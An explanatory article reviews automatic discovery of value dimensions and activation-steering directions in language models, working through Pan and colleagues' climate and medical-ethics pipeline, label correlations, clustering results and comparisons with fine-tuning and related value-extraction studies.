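# Automatic discovery of value dimensions and steering directions in language models

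## What value dimensions and steering directions are

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by adding a vector to the numbers the model computes as it generates text. Early work used it to shift topic and sentiment. Some researchers now use it to shift how much an answer emphasizes one value, such as social justice, over another, such as factual accuracy. They also try to find the values and the vectors automatically from a set of questions about a domain.

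Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, imagine three people asking a model, "Should we invest in nuclear energy to combat climate change?" An economist wants an answer that weighs construction costs against the time it takes to cut emissions. An environmental justice advocate wants to know where the plants would go, and whether marginalised communities would be more likely than others to live next to them. An intergenerational ethicist, who studies what the living owe to people not yet born, wants the answer to address waste that someone will have to guard for thousands of years. A balanced answer could be correct and still disappoint all three. A standard model gives each of them roughly that answer, because developers usually train towards an average of many people's preferences. Work on models that can serve people with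 different values is called pluralistic alignment.

A value dimension is a named consideration that an answer can stress more or less. Pan and colleagues settle on four for climate questions: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and future ethics, which covers ecology, precaution and duties to later generations. The economist's request falls mostly under technology and economics, the advocate's under social justice, and the ethicist's under future ethics. A dimension describes an answer's emphasis and does not determine which side the answer takes. An answer that stresses social justice could oppose a new plant because of who would live beside it, or support it because it would replace a coal plant in a poor district.

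### Where the lists of values come from

Many starting lists draw on two psychological theories, both of which describe what people care about rather than what they should care about. Schwartz (2022) treats values as desirable goals that hold across situations and that each person ranks by importance. His theory of basic values has ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. He arranges them in a circle around two oppositions. Openness to change (self-direction, stimulation) conflicts with conservation (security, conformity, tradition), and self-enhancement (power, achievement) conflicts with self-transcendence (benevolence, universalism). Hedonism belongs partly to openness and partly to self-enhancement. Moral Foundations Theory, developed by Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and others, starts from moral intuitions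 instead of goals. Its original version has five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (2009) reports four studies in which liberals relied on care and fairness more than on the other three, while conservatives used all five more evenly. Later versions of the theory often add liberty as a sixth.

Neither theory includes cost-effectiveness or factual accuracy, which any list for climate policy needs. Pan and colleagues therefore add considerations from environmental ethics and begin with twelve candidate dimensions, which they later merge into the four above. Schwartz also notes that almost any action bears on more than one value. This matters for steering because the same is true of text. A paragraph about flood victims in a poor district touches on care, fairness and ecology, so a method that tries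 to raise only one of these has to separate values that ordinary writing combines.

### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes the list through a stack of layers. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) describes each layer as having an attention mechanism, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token's numbers separately. Each layer adds its result to the numbers it received, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the final list into a probability for every possible next token, adds one token to the end of the text, and repeats the process.

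The activation, or hidden state, usually written h, is the list of numbers a model holds for one token at one layer. It has 1,600 entries in GPT-2-XL, an older model that Turner and colleagues used in several experiments, and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models in the climate study.

A list of 4,096 numbers also describes a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. In trained models, researchers can often find a direction in that space that corresponds to a recognisable property of the text. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites truthfulness, refusal and sentiment as examples. Nobody designed the models to have these directions, and there may not be a clean one for every value that a psychologist or policy analyst can name.

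### Adding a direction

The basic operation is short enough to write on one line:

h' = h + αd

Here d is the steering direction, α is a number that sets the strength, and h' is the activation that the rest of the model uses. Suppose activations had only two entries, with h = (2, 1), d = (0.6, 0.8) and α = 5. Then αd = (3, 4) and h' = (5, 5). Because d has length 1, the activation has moved 5 units in the direction of d. A negative α would move it in the opposite direction.

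Turner and colleagues obtained d from a single pair of prompts. They ran the model on "Love" and on "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer, and subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations. They scaled the difference and added it at the same layer while the model processed a new prompt. Given "I hate you because", the model continued with an insult when unsteered and with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever" when steered. Word counts across many completions give firmer evidence. With a vector for weddings added at the best layer of GPT-2-XL, more than 90 per cent of completions were about weddings, compared with about 2 per cent without it.

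Later methods still add a vector to the activations, but they differ in how they compute it and where they add it. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) computes the direction from a dataset of contrasting pairs, so that the quirks of any one pair matter less. Turner and colleagues added their vector at only some token positions, whereas *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) describes the common practice of adding it at every token the model generates. The model computes later layers and tokens from the altered activations, so a change at one layer can affect a whole answer.

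Pan and colleagues set the steering strength so that the added vector is about 15 per cent as long as the activation. They judged a push of around 4 per cent too weak to stand out from noise, and a very large push can damage the writing. The effect of steering is also harder to measure for values than for a topic such as weddings, because counting words like "bride" and "groom" can't show whether an answer stresses fairness. Pan and colleagues therefore ask another language model to compare the steered answer with the unsteered one.

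For several values at once, the formula becomes a sum:

h' = h + Σ α_k d_k

Each value dimension k has its own direction d_k and coefficient α_k. With four dimensions, the method adds the sum of the four scaled directions to h. This sum is a single vector, so steering towards four values takes hardly more computation during generation than steering towards one.

### The preference vector

The coefficients come from a person's request, expressed as a preference vector w that lists how much extra emphasis the person wants on each dimension. With the four climate dimensions in the order accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, future ethics, the vector w = (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0) puts a good deal of extra emphasis on accuracy, less on technology and economics, and none on the other two. The environmental justice advocate might send (0, 0, 1, 0), which is called a one-hot preference because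 it emphasizes a single dimension. The simplest way to get the coefficients from w is to multiply each weight by an overall strength. At a strength of 20, the first example gives 14, 6, 0 and 0. This works badly when the directions overlap, since a push along one is then partly a push along the others, so Pan and colleagues adjust the coefficients for the overlap before applying them.

A zero in Pan and colleagues' vector means that steering should leave that dimension unchanged, so an answer steered with (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0) may still mention poor communities if the unsteered answer did. In *Steerable Pluralism*, Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025) also represent a person's values as a list of numbers from 0 to 1, but a zero there means that the response should show a low level of that value. Their method chooses among several ready-made responses rather than changing the activations. A language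 model scores each response on each value, and the method picks the one whose scores are closest to the target. With six moral foundations and seven levels for each, there are 117,649 possible targets.

Pan and colleagues argue that numerical weights are an advantage over written instructions because a ratio such as 0.7 to 0.3 does not fit naturally into a sentence. But Adams and colleagues wrote the target out in words for one of the methods they compared with their own, which weakens the argument. The instructions that Pan and colleagues tested named the values but left out the weights, so their comparison cannot show whether a model would follow weights in a prompt. They also do not claim that a reader could reliably tell apart the answers from two nearby vectors. The preference vector lets a program state a request precisely, but how precisely the text follows it has to be measured.

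### Fine-tuning and reward models

The established way to change a model's emphasis is to train it further. Fine-tuning continues the training on new examples and alters the model's weights, the billions of stored numbers that determine how it computes each layer. To judge which answers are better, developers often use a reward model, a second model that learns from people's choices between answers and then scores new answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. Adams and colleagues point out that a single score can reflect people's preferences only on average, which is a weakness for this purpose. The economist and the advocate disagree about which answer is better, so the score has to fall somewhere between their judgments.

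Developers can train for several objectives separately, and Pan and colleagues grant that such methods achieve strong results. But when preferences change, a new weighting of the objectives requires either more training or a set of separately trained versions. Rewarded Soups, one of the methods they discuss, takes the second approach: it trains one version of the model per reward and blends their weights in whatever proportion someone wants. Changing the proportion then takes little compute, but a value that nobody thought of at the start still needs its own training run. Turner and colleagues add that fine-tuning and RLHF can have side effects on a model's performance in other areas.

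Steering doesn't change the model's weights, so a service could use one vector for the economist's question and another for the advocate's a second later, and removing the vector restores the original model. This flexibility matters little to an organisation with settled preferences that its users broadly share, and training may well be the better choice there. It matters much more when many groups use the same model or priorities shift from month to month. But it isn't a reason to choose steering over a written instruction, which is just as easy to change. Pan and colleagues found no significant difference between written instructions and their best steering method when the request concerned a single value.

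### What the methods still need

The method needs no fine-tuning or reward model, but the operator must be able to read and change the activations while the model runs. Pan and colleagues used Llama and Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download and run. A customer who can only exchange text with a company's model can't access the activations h, and so can't add a steering direction to them.

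A person or a model must also label which values each question involves. Pan and colleagues used a DeepSeek model to label each of 1,255 climate questions from StackExchange with a yes or no for every candidate dimension. If the model applies a narrow definition of what counts as a question about liberty, the resulting dimensions will reflect that definition.

The method also needs prompts that express each value, so Pan and colleagues are too generous in describing their pipeline as free of manual prompt engineering. Their main steering directions come from comparing the model's activations under a neutral prompt with its activations under a persona prompt, which tells the model to answer as a person who holds the value. The wording of the persona prompt probably affects the resulting direction, since when they tested prompts without steering, the strongest of three phrasings had more than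 twice the effect of the weakest.

With these ingredients, the pipeline of Pan and colleagues runs in four stages:

1. To find the dimensions, a language model labels the domain questions for each candidate value, and the researchers merge the candidates that tend to occur together.
2. To extract the directions, they average the difference between the model's activations under a persona prompt and under a neutral one, separately for each dimension.
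3. To deal with overlap, they measure how far each direction points the same way as the others and compute a correction from those measurements.
4. To steer, they apply the correction to a person's preference vector and add the resulting combination of directions to the activations while the model writes its answer.

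## From a set of domain questions to a few value dimensions

Pan and colleagues start from 1,255 climate questions posted on the question-and-answer network StackExchange. The questions include how to get a landlord to install better insulation, how pollution in Los Angeles compares with the 1970s, and how a privatised society would handle disputes over air and water. The first stage of the pipeline reduces these questions to four value dimensions.

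The labels can only cover concerns that appear in the questions, so the choice of source affects the result. StackExchange sites favour questions that somebody can answer, so the collection probably leans towards facts and practical problems. People in a fishing village or a coal town might raise other concerns.

### The starting list

The table shows what each of the twelve candidates covers, the share of questions the model labelled as involving it, and the final dimension that includes it.

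| Candidate dimension | What it covers | Share of questions | Final dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Factual precision, scientific evidence | 91.4% | Accuracy |
| Efficiency | Cost-effectiveness, good use of resources | 34.9% | Technology and economics |
| Technological optimism | Innovation, engineering solutions | 23.7% | Technology and economics |
| Present equity | Fair distribution, vulnerable communities | 18.3% | Social justice |
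| Procedural fairness | Democratic process, public participation | 16.4% | Social justice |
| Care | Empathy, welfare of affected people | 16.0% | Social justice |
| Liberty | Individual autonomy, freedom from regulation | 11.4% | Social justice |
| Ecology | Ecosystem health, biodiversity | 41.9% | Future ethics |
| Future equity | Obligations to later generations | 28.9% | Future ethics |
| Precaution | Avoiding risk, the precautionary principle | 27.5% | Future ethics |
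| Resilience | Capacity to adapt, robust systems | 20.0% | Future ethics |
| Tradition | Cultural continuity, established practices | 11.1% | None |

The shares add up to 341.5 per cent, so questions have about 3.4 yes labels on average, and accuracy is nearly always one of them.

Any starting list of values leaves some out. *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values* (Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle, 2012) combined earlier studies to test how Schwartz's ten values relate to one another. Only one of those ten, tradition, appears among the climate candidates under its own name. Security, another of the ten, does not, though it matters a good deal in energy policy. For a minister worried about depending on imported gas, the closest candidate is resilience. The labelling can't add energy security to the list, however many questions mention imported gas, because the model only answers yes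 or no about values the researchers have already named.

### Labelling the questions

Applying twelve labels to each question requires 15,060 yes/no decisions. Automation saves the most work at this step, since a team of people would need weeks to label the same questions carefully and would have to start over whenever someone revised the list of labels.

Pan and colleagues publish a short description of each candidate but not the full labelling instructions, so it's hard to tell how strictly the model applied each definition. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which proposes a statistical test for deciding when a model may replace human annotators, prints the instructions for a comparable task with climate news. The model must answer no unless the article mentions a theme explicitly, and one question sets a 70 per cent threshold for what an article predominantly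 discusses. A question about insulation would probably not involve ecology under a rule that strict, but it might under a looser one, because insulation saves fuel and burning less fuel protects ecosystems.

The climate labels also come from a single model, and the researchers report no human check of them. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) uses several models for a similar task, having each independently mark which of Schwartz's ten values a World Values Survey item involves and then taking a majority vote. Voting removes one model's errors but not those that all the models share, which could be common if they learned from similar text.

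People can catch some of those shared mistakes. In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to list the values, rights and duties at stake in 31,000 everyday situations, then had crowdworkers check a tenth of the output. Three annotators judged each item, and all three rated it good in 91 per cent of cases. Asked what GPT-4 had missed, annotators suggested an addition only 0.35 per cent of the time. These results are encouraging for labelling by model in general, but they concern a different model and mostly personal dilemmas, and it's easier to approve a list than to think of what is missing from it. A similar check of the climate labels would cover about 126 questions, which is far less work than the 100,000 or more judgments that Pan and colleagues later collected to measure steering.

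### From labels to groups

To decide which candidates belong together, the researchers looked at correlations between the labels. For two yes/no labels, the correlation compares how often both are yes with how often that would happen by chance:

r = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of questions with each label, and p₁₂ is the share with both. The result is 0 when the labels are unrelated and 1 when they always agree.

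Efficiency applies to 34.9 per cent of the questions and technological optimism to 23.7 per cent. If the two were unrelated, both would apply to about 8.3 per cent (0.349 × 0.237). But 38.2 per cent of the questions have at least one of the two labels, so 20.4 per cent (34.9 + 23.7 − 38.2) have both. The formula gives (0.204 − 0.083) / 0.203, or about 0.60, the correlation that Pan and colleagues report. They merge the two labels into "technology and economics".

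Present equity, care, procedural fairness and liberty correlate with one another at 0.46 to 0.64, and together form the social justice dimension. Future equity, precaution, ecology and resilience correlate at 0.46 to 0.63, and form the future ethics dimension. Accuracy remains separate because it correlates negatively with every other value, at −0.15 to −0.50. The researchers attribute this to the fact that purely factual questions seldom raise conflicts between values. That seems reasonable, but the negative correlations depend on the roughly 108 questions that the model labelled as not involving accuracy.

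The researchers drop tradition at this point without giving a reason. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, since tradition applies to 11.1 per cent of questions and liberty, which they kept, to 11.4 per cent. Perhaps tradition correlated too weakly with the other candidates to join a group and seemed too minor to stand alone, but the published figures don't settle this. The twelve candidates make 66 pairs, and the reported correlation ranges cover only pairs within groups and pairs that include accuracy. No correlations are reported for the other 42 pairs, so readers can't check whether ecology, for example, correlates more strongly with future equity than with care.

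### One question through the labels

Consider an invented question: "Our county approved a wind farm without a public hearing. How much will it actually cut our emissions?" A labelling model would probably answer yes for accuracy because the person wants a quantity, for technological optimism because a wind farm is an engineering solution, and for procedural fairness because there was no public hearing. Suppose it answers no for the other nine.

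A question is labeled 1 on a merged dimension if any of the original dimensions in that group applies to it. This question gets a 1 for technology and economics because technological optimism applies, and a 1 for social justice because procedural fairness applies. Its merged labels are (1, 1, 1, 0), in the order accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and future ethics.

A question about whether heat pump subsidies reach poor tenants could get the same four merged labels from a different set of specific values, with yes for accuracy, efficiency, present equity and care. The two questions otherwise have little in common, since the earlier one is about who had a say and this one is about who gets the money. *VALUEFLOW*, a 2026 framework for steering models towards values at different strengths, criticises earlier value extraction for often ignoring hierarchy. The "any member" rule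 has this weakness because it keeps only the broad value, whereas *VALUEFLOW* would count the specific and broad values as separate levels.

The rule also makes the merged dimension sensitive to wrong yes labels. If the model labelled the wind farm question yes for ecology because turbines can affect birds, the question would count for future ethics too. Suppose a model wrongly answers yes 5 per cent of the time, independently, for each of the four members of a group. About 19 per cent of the questions that involve none of the four would then count for the merged dimension. A wrong no does less damage, because another member of the group will often apply anyway.

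Across the whole collection, accuracy applies to 91.4 per cent of questions, technology and economics to 38.2 per cent, social justice to 27.6 per cent and future ethics to 49.3 per cent.

### Removing one candidate at a time

Pan and colleagues tested how much the merged labels depend on any one candidate. They removed each candidate in turn, applied the rule to the remaining members, and counted the questions whose merged label changed. A label changes only if the removed candidate was the only member that applied. In the wind farm example, removing procedural fairness would change the social justice label from yes to no.

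| Candidate removed | Merged dimension | Questions whose label changes |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Technology and economics | 14.4% |
| Technological optimism | Technology and economics | 3.3% |
| Present equity | Social justice | 1.9% |
| Care | Social justice | 3.2% |
| Procedural fairness | Social justice | 3.3% |
| Liberty | Social justice | 1.2% |
| Ecology | Future ethics | 10.0% |
| Future equity | Future ethics | 1.7% |
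| Precaution | Future ethics | 1.0% |
| Resilience | Future ethics | 1.8% |

The percentages, at most 14.4 per cent, understate the effect because they include questions that never counted for the dimension and so could not change. Only 38.2 per cent of questions count for technology and economics, and removing efficiency eliminates well over a third of these. For ecology and future ethics, the equivalent figure is about a fifth.

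The same numbers give some support to the grouping, because they show that labels in the same group often appear together. The four social justice rows add up to 9.6 per cent, which is the share of all questions that involve exactly one of that dimension's labels. The dimension covers 27.6 per cent of all questions, so about two-thirds of its questions involve at least two of its labels. The proportion is about 70 per cent for future ethics and a little over half for technology and economics.

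"Stability" here refers only to the effect of removing a group member, though. The test leaves everything else fixed, so it can't show how the labels would change with a different model or different definitions, or what would happen if a candidate moved to another group.

### What the four dimensions keep

The researchers state that the four dimensions capture 82.5 per cent of the variance in labels across questions, but they don't show how they calculated this. The figure could come from principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the weighted combinations of variables that preserve the most variation. However, the merged dimensions are yes/no labels rather than weighted combinations. They treat one member the same as four, and they leave out tradition.

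The published shares allow a rough check of the 82.5 per cent figure. If each candidate's label is predicted only from the merged label it belongs to, the merged label accounts for about 87 per cent of the variance in efficiency and about 26 per cent in resilience. The average over the eleven remaining candidates is about 56 per cent. The 82.5 per cent could still be correct, since it may measure something else, and using all four merged labels together would predict each candidate somewhat better. But the lower average is a reason to doubt that the figure means four yes/no labels preserve four-fifths of the information in the original twelve.

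Pan and colleagues also sorted the questions by their four merged labels using k-means, which divides items into a chosen number of groups of similar items. The largest group, with 43.6 per cent of the questions, involves accuracy and almost nothing else. Another 17.6 per cent combine accuracy with future ethics, and 17.1 per cent combine it with technology and economics. The remaining 21.8 per cent are complex policy questions that tend to involve all four dimensions. The groups are well separated, with a silhouette score of 0.725 out of a maximum of 1, but this is not surprising because four yes/no labels allow only sixteen combinations. Sorting the model's activations without any labels produced nothing that resembled values.

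Social justice is a separate dimension on the list, but none of the four groups centres on it. Most questions that involve it seem to fall among the complex policy questions, mixed with other subjects, so it is rarely a separate subject in the data.

### Occurring together and belonging together

Merging values by correlation combines those that arise in the same questions, even if their meanings differ and different people hold them. A question about banning petrol cars could involve both liberty and care, because drivers want to choose their own cars and people near busy roads want cleaner air. The two labels would then correlate because the values conflict, which may help explain why liberty ended up under social justice.

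Psychologists usually measure how values correlate across people rather than across questions. The circular structure that Steinmetz and colleagues tested concerns people's priorities, so under the theory, someone who cares a lot about tradition should care less about self-direction. Across questions, the two values could easily be positively correlated. A question about whether owners in a historic town should be free to put solar panels on old roofs involves both, and they would correlate strongly in a collection full of such questions. Correlations across questions show which subjects come up together, but they can't establish which values a person would want an answer to stress together.

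Another way to shorten a list is to remove values that mean nearly the same thing. For each situation, Sorensen and colleagues' system generates 100 candidate values, rights and duties, discards those it rates as irrelevant, and then removes near-duplicates by comparing their text. It would probably treat "honesty" and "truthfulness" as one value while keeping "liberty" and "care" separate. Their dataset still contains about 4,200 distinct values, which is a drawback for steering because Pan and colleagues' method needs a separate direction for every dimension.

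*VISPA* (2026) keeps a pool of value directions based on established lists and selects the relevant ones for each input instead of merging them, so liberty and care can remain separate and neither has to appear when it doesn't apply. The advantage of a fixed set of four dimensions is that someone who wants more emphasis on future ethics can send the same preference vector with every climate question, and an organisation can compare the results over time. A standing request like this is harder to define if the list changes from question to question.

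### A second domain: medical ethics

Pan and colleagues repeated the procedure for medical ethics, starting with the four principles in Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's widely taught account of the field: respect for autonomy, beneficence (doing good for the patient), non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. They added evidence, public health and precaution. The same merging procedure reduced these seven candidates to autonomy, care duties, distributive ethics and evidence.

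The researchers were already using "care duties" as their label for beneficence and "distributive ethics" for justice, so the final list is four of the original seven candidates. Non-maleficence, public health and precaution are no longer separate dimensions. The researchers don't report how often each candidate applied, how the labels correlated, or which groups now include the other three. Care duties most likely includes non-maleficence.

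If so, the merger removes a distinction that doctors use. For a surgeon deciding whether to attempt a risky operation, the duty to help may favour operating while the duty to avoid harm favours waiting. A patient who cares more about avoiding harm could not express that with a single weight on care duties. The two principles probably come up in the same questions because they often conflict, and a method based on correlation would therefore merge them.

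The medical labels are also hard to assess. The researchers report 96.6 per cent agreement between "judge annotations" and a held-out check, but they don't explain who did the check or whether it covered the value labels. Corrected steering later worked about as well in medicine as on climate, so the procedure can be repeated in another field. But in both fields, the content of the dimensions came mostly from lists people had already written.

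### What is automatic and what people chose

Once the list and definitions exist, a model can label any number of questions, so nobody has to read all 1,255. A few lines of code can then calculate the correlations, and the "any member" rule produces the merged labels. An organisation with a new set of questions could repeat these steps in a day and see which of its proposed values hardly ever come up.

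People determined the content of the dimensions by choosing the source of the questions, the twelve candidates and their definitions, and which groups to form. Pan and colleagues describe the grouping in two ways. In their main account, they call it "thematic grouping", informed by the correlations and by how well the groups fit established theories of morality. When they later experiment with longer lists, they call it "correlation clustering". Anyone could reproduce the groups from the same labels using a clustering algorithm with a published threshold, but thematic grouping depends partly on what the researchers consider a theme. Because they also used fit with existing theories as a guide, agreement with those theories is weak evidence that the groups are right.

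The researchers seem to have had room for choice in selecting the dimensions for their experiment. They used eight: accuracy, ecology, efficiency, future equity, present equity, precaution, resilience and technological optimism. They left out care, procedural fairness, liberty and tradition, the four least common candidates in the data. Keeping the eight most common candidates would produce this list, but merging strictly in order of correlation probably would not, since all four future-oriented candidates remain separate even though some of them correlate at up to 0.63. The researchers also chose the number of dimensions. They argue for a short list because steering directions become harder to separate as their number grows.

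The later stages depend more on the dimensions' names than on the questions' labels. To compute their main steering directions, the researchers use a persona prompt for each merged dimension and average over all 1,255 questions, whatever their labels. The judge model receives a one-sentence description of the dimension. In a separately tested set of prompts, the social justice persona is an environmental justice advocate who focuses on equity, vulnerable communities and the fair distribution of burdens. That description doesn't mention public participation, although procedural fairness helped to define the dimension. If the persona used for steering has a similar emphasis, an answer steered towards social justice may not mention the missing hearing in the wind farm question, even though the missing hearing was the only reason the question was labelled social justice.

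For these reasons, "automatic discovery" overstates what happens in this stage. The model identifies which of the researchers' values come up in each question, and the researchers turn the results into dimensions.

### What a yes label means

A yes label records that a question involves a value, but not whether the person asking wants the answer to stress that value. The person asking about the wind farm may want a figure in tonnes of carbon dioxide and regard the hearing as background. The question would get the same labels if a neighbour asked it in the same words, but was angry about the hearing and wanted to know whether the benefits could justify skipping it.

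Sorensen and colleagues distinguish relevance, which is whether a value bears on a situation, from valence, which is whether it counts for or against an action. When someone considers lying to protect a friend's feelings, honesty and the friend's well-being are both relevant, but honesty counts against the lie and the friend's well-being counts in favour of it. Economic well-being is not relevant. The climate labels record only relevance. That is enough for steering emphasis, but the labels don't show how important each value is. A passing mention of cost and a question entirely about cost both get a yes for efficiency.

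Information about how important each value is has to come from people. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, the models' labels determine only which values a survey item concerns. The respondents' answers, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, show how strongly each person endorses those values. Pan and colleagues have an equivalent of these labels but no survey. Their preference vector is supposed to represent a person's priorities, but it can only assign weights to the four existing dimensions, and nobody asked the economist, the advocate or the ethicist whether those were the right four.

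The accuracy label reveals little about a question because it applies to 91.4 per cent of them. A program that always answered yes would agree with the model that often, so a probe trained to detect accuracy can easily score high. Future ethics divides the collection almost exactly in half, so its label distinguishes between questions far better. Accuracy may still be worth steering, because two answers to the same question can differ a great deal in how much evidence they give, even if every question calls for some. But that reason is based on what people want from answers, and the researchers could have put accuracy on the list without labelling any questions.

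## Looking for values without a starting list

The climate labels could cover only the values that researchers had listed. Pan and colleagues also tried working without a list. They collected 6,637 questions on ten subjects, including immigration, gun control, criminal justice and medical ethics, with 374 to 800 questions on each. They ran each question through Llama-3.1-8B and recorded the activation for its last token at layer 20. The model has processed the whole question by that point, so this activation can represent all of it. They then used an algorithm to group the activations without any labels. The groups reflected the form and breadth of the questions rather than the values at stake.

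### Sorting activations with k-means

The algorithm was k-means, which they also used on the merged climate labels. It places K points, or centres, among the activations, where K is the chosen number of groups, and assigns each activation to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its group, assigns the activations again, and stops when nothing changes. Each round reduces this total:

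Σ ‖h_i − c(i)‖²

Here h_i is the activation for question i, and c(i) is the centre of that question's group.

Pan and colleagues tried every K from 2 to 8 and kept the one with the highest silhouette score. For a single question, let a be the average distance to the other questions in its group and b the average distance to the questions in the nearest other group. Its silhouette is:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

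The score for the whole grouping is the average of s over all questions. It approaches 1 when the groups are tight and far apart, and it is close to 0 when questions are about as near to the next group as to their own. Criminal justice had the lowest score of the ten subjects, 0.09, which is the value of s when a = 10 and b = 11. Energy policy had the highest, 0.26, which means the next group is only about a third further away than a question's own.

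K = 2 scored best for all ten subjects. When the researchers read the questions, they saw that the two groups separated yes/no questions from open-ended ones, and narrow factual questions from broad policy questions. Two was also the smallest number they could have chosen, because the silhouette score requires at least two groups. With scores this low, the result probably means that the activations form no clear groups, rather than that each subject has two natural kinds of question.

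The researchers also compared the centres across subjects using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in exactly the same direction. The similarities exceeded 0.90, and they conclude that the algorithm had found the same generic features of language each time. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because activations in a language model often share a large common component whatever the text, so two averages can point in nearly the same direction even if the questions behind them differ. The comparison would be more informative alongside the similarity between the two centres within a single subject.

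### Why the largest differences need not concern values

Suppose activations had only two entries. The first is 10 for open-ended questions and −10 for yes/no questions. The second is 1 for questions that involve fairness and −1 for the rest. If all four combinations are equally common, splitting the questions by format puts the centres at (10, 0) and (−10, 0), and every question lies at a squared distance of 1 from its centre. Splitting them by fairness puts the centres at (0, 1) and (0, −1), and every squared distance is 100. K-means would therefore split by format, even though the second entry alone identifies the questions that involve fairness.

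A probe could use that second entry because its training labels show which questions involve fairness. Pan and colleagues explain their own result similarly. Their probes detect values with an average F1 score of just under 0.8, where 1 is perfect. (F1 combines the share of relevant questions that a probe catches with the share of its yes answers that are right.) The activations therefore contain information about values, but Pan and colleagues argue that it lies in directions along which the activations vary little.

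When a model reads value statements, its activations can vary mostly along a direction that isn't a value dimension. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025), a model had to support or oppose each of 175 value statements. The researchers calculated the first principal component of its activations, which is the direction along which they vary most. In the later layers, a statement's position along this direction closely tracked the model's verdict. Pushing activations along it also changed the model's answers in a separate task about the sentiment of texts. The component therefore reflected which side the model took, rather than what its answer stressed, as a value dimension would. This was partly because the researchers had chosen the statements to get roughly equal numbers of supporting and opposing verdicts.

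The clustering result doesn't rule out other searches of this kind, because Pan and colleagues tested only one algorithm at one layer of one model. K-means also puts each question in a single group, but a question can involve several values. The climate questions averaged 3.4 yes labels each. An algorithm that allows groups to overlap might do better, and so might one that first removes differences due to format.

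### Letting a model write its own labels

A language model can also name the values in a text in its own words. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, used this approach on conversations between the public and Claude, the assistant made by their employer, Anthropic. They sampled 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude's answers required judgment and not just facts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then listed the values Claude expressed in each conversation, using one to four words per value.

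This produced 3,307 different values. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4 per cent of the conversations and professionalism in 22.9 per cent, but three-quarters of the values each appeared in less than 0.04 per cent. The list includes national security, which is close to the concern about imported gas that was missing from the twelve climate candidates. It also has separate entries for patient autonomy, team autonomy and learner autonomy, which a shorter list would probably combine.

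Huang and colleagues also used k-means to organise the labels, but they applied it to numerical representations of the value names. Names such as "patient autonomy" are not questions, so the difference between yes/no and open-ended questions that dominated Pan and colleagues' clusters could not arise. A language model then proposed broader categories and assigned the values to them. The result has 266 groups at the lowest level, 26 at the next and five at the top: practical, epistemic (knowledge and reasoning), social, protective and personal.

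The researchers did not have to train a model for any of this, but they wrote the definition of a value that Claude applied and decided beforehand that the top level would have five groups. They also reviewed every group, and where the model's suggested name or the description seemed unclear or wrong, they rewrote it.

Practical and epistemic values made up more than half of the values expressed, which supports Pan and colleagues' decision to add efficiency and accuracy to the values they took from psychology. The labels seem reasonable, since six reviewers who examined 80 conversations agreed with Claude's list of values in 98.8 per cent of cases. However, the reviewers saw Claude's labels before judging them, and nobody measured how often the reviewers agreed with one another.

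It is less clear whose values these are. When someone asks for a prayer, religious devotion shapes what Claude writes, but the devotion may belong only to the person who asked. The labels also describe what Claude gave people, which may not be what they wanted. The researchers looked for users' own values too. To protect privacy, they counted only values that people stated outright, and they found none in 54.9 per cent of conversations. Someone seeking value dimensions for climate policy might learn more by applying the same procedure to consultation responses or public meeting transcripts, where people tend to state their priorities.

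### Building a value system from differences between models

Psychologists have long derived lists of values from dictionaries, assuming that a language develops words for the differences between people that matter most. They collect value words, remove near-synonyms, ask people to rate the rest, and look for words whose ratings rise and fall together. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) automates these steps and studies language models instead of people.

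The researchers started with four existing collections of model-written text. One model picked out the statements that expressed a value, and a second, which Sorensen and colleagues had trained for their work on everyday situations, named the values behind them. That gave 1,183 different values. The researchers then removed near-duplicates, keeping the more common of any two that overlapped, which left 123.

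Next, they had a model write a question to bring out each value, giving it a sample question about whether to choose a career you love or one that pays well. They put all 123 questions to 33 language models, each under 21 different instructions, for a total of 693 "subjects" and about 85,000 answers. Another model, already trained to recognise values in text, scored the answers on every value. Principal component analysis of the scores produced five factors, which the researchers call social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. Their plot of the components suggested five or six factors, and they kept five because these were reliable. They also dropped about 30 values that didn't clearly fit the pattern.

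These factors would make poor dimensions for climate questions. Social responsibility covers more than 40 values. These include equity, environmental sustainability and accuracy, which Pan and colleagues list under three separate dimensions. Efficiency falls under rule-following, along with punctuality and law-abiding behaviour, so an economist who wanted more attention to costs would have to ask for more rule-following.

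The 21 instructions also brought a list of values back into the process. One just tells the model to be a helpful assistant. Nearly all the others describe an assistant with a goal from an expanded version of Schwartz's list, such as having an exciting life or obeying all rules and laws. The instructions must have caused much of the variation between subjects, which helps explain why risk-taking and rule-following emerged as factors.

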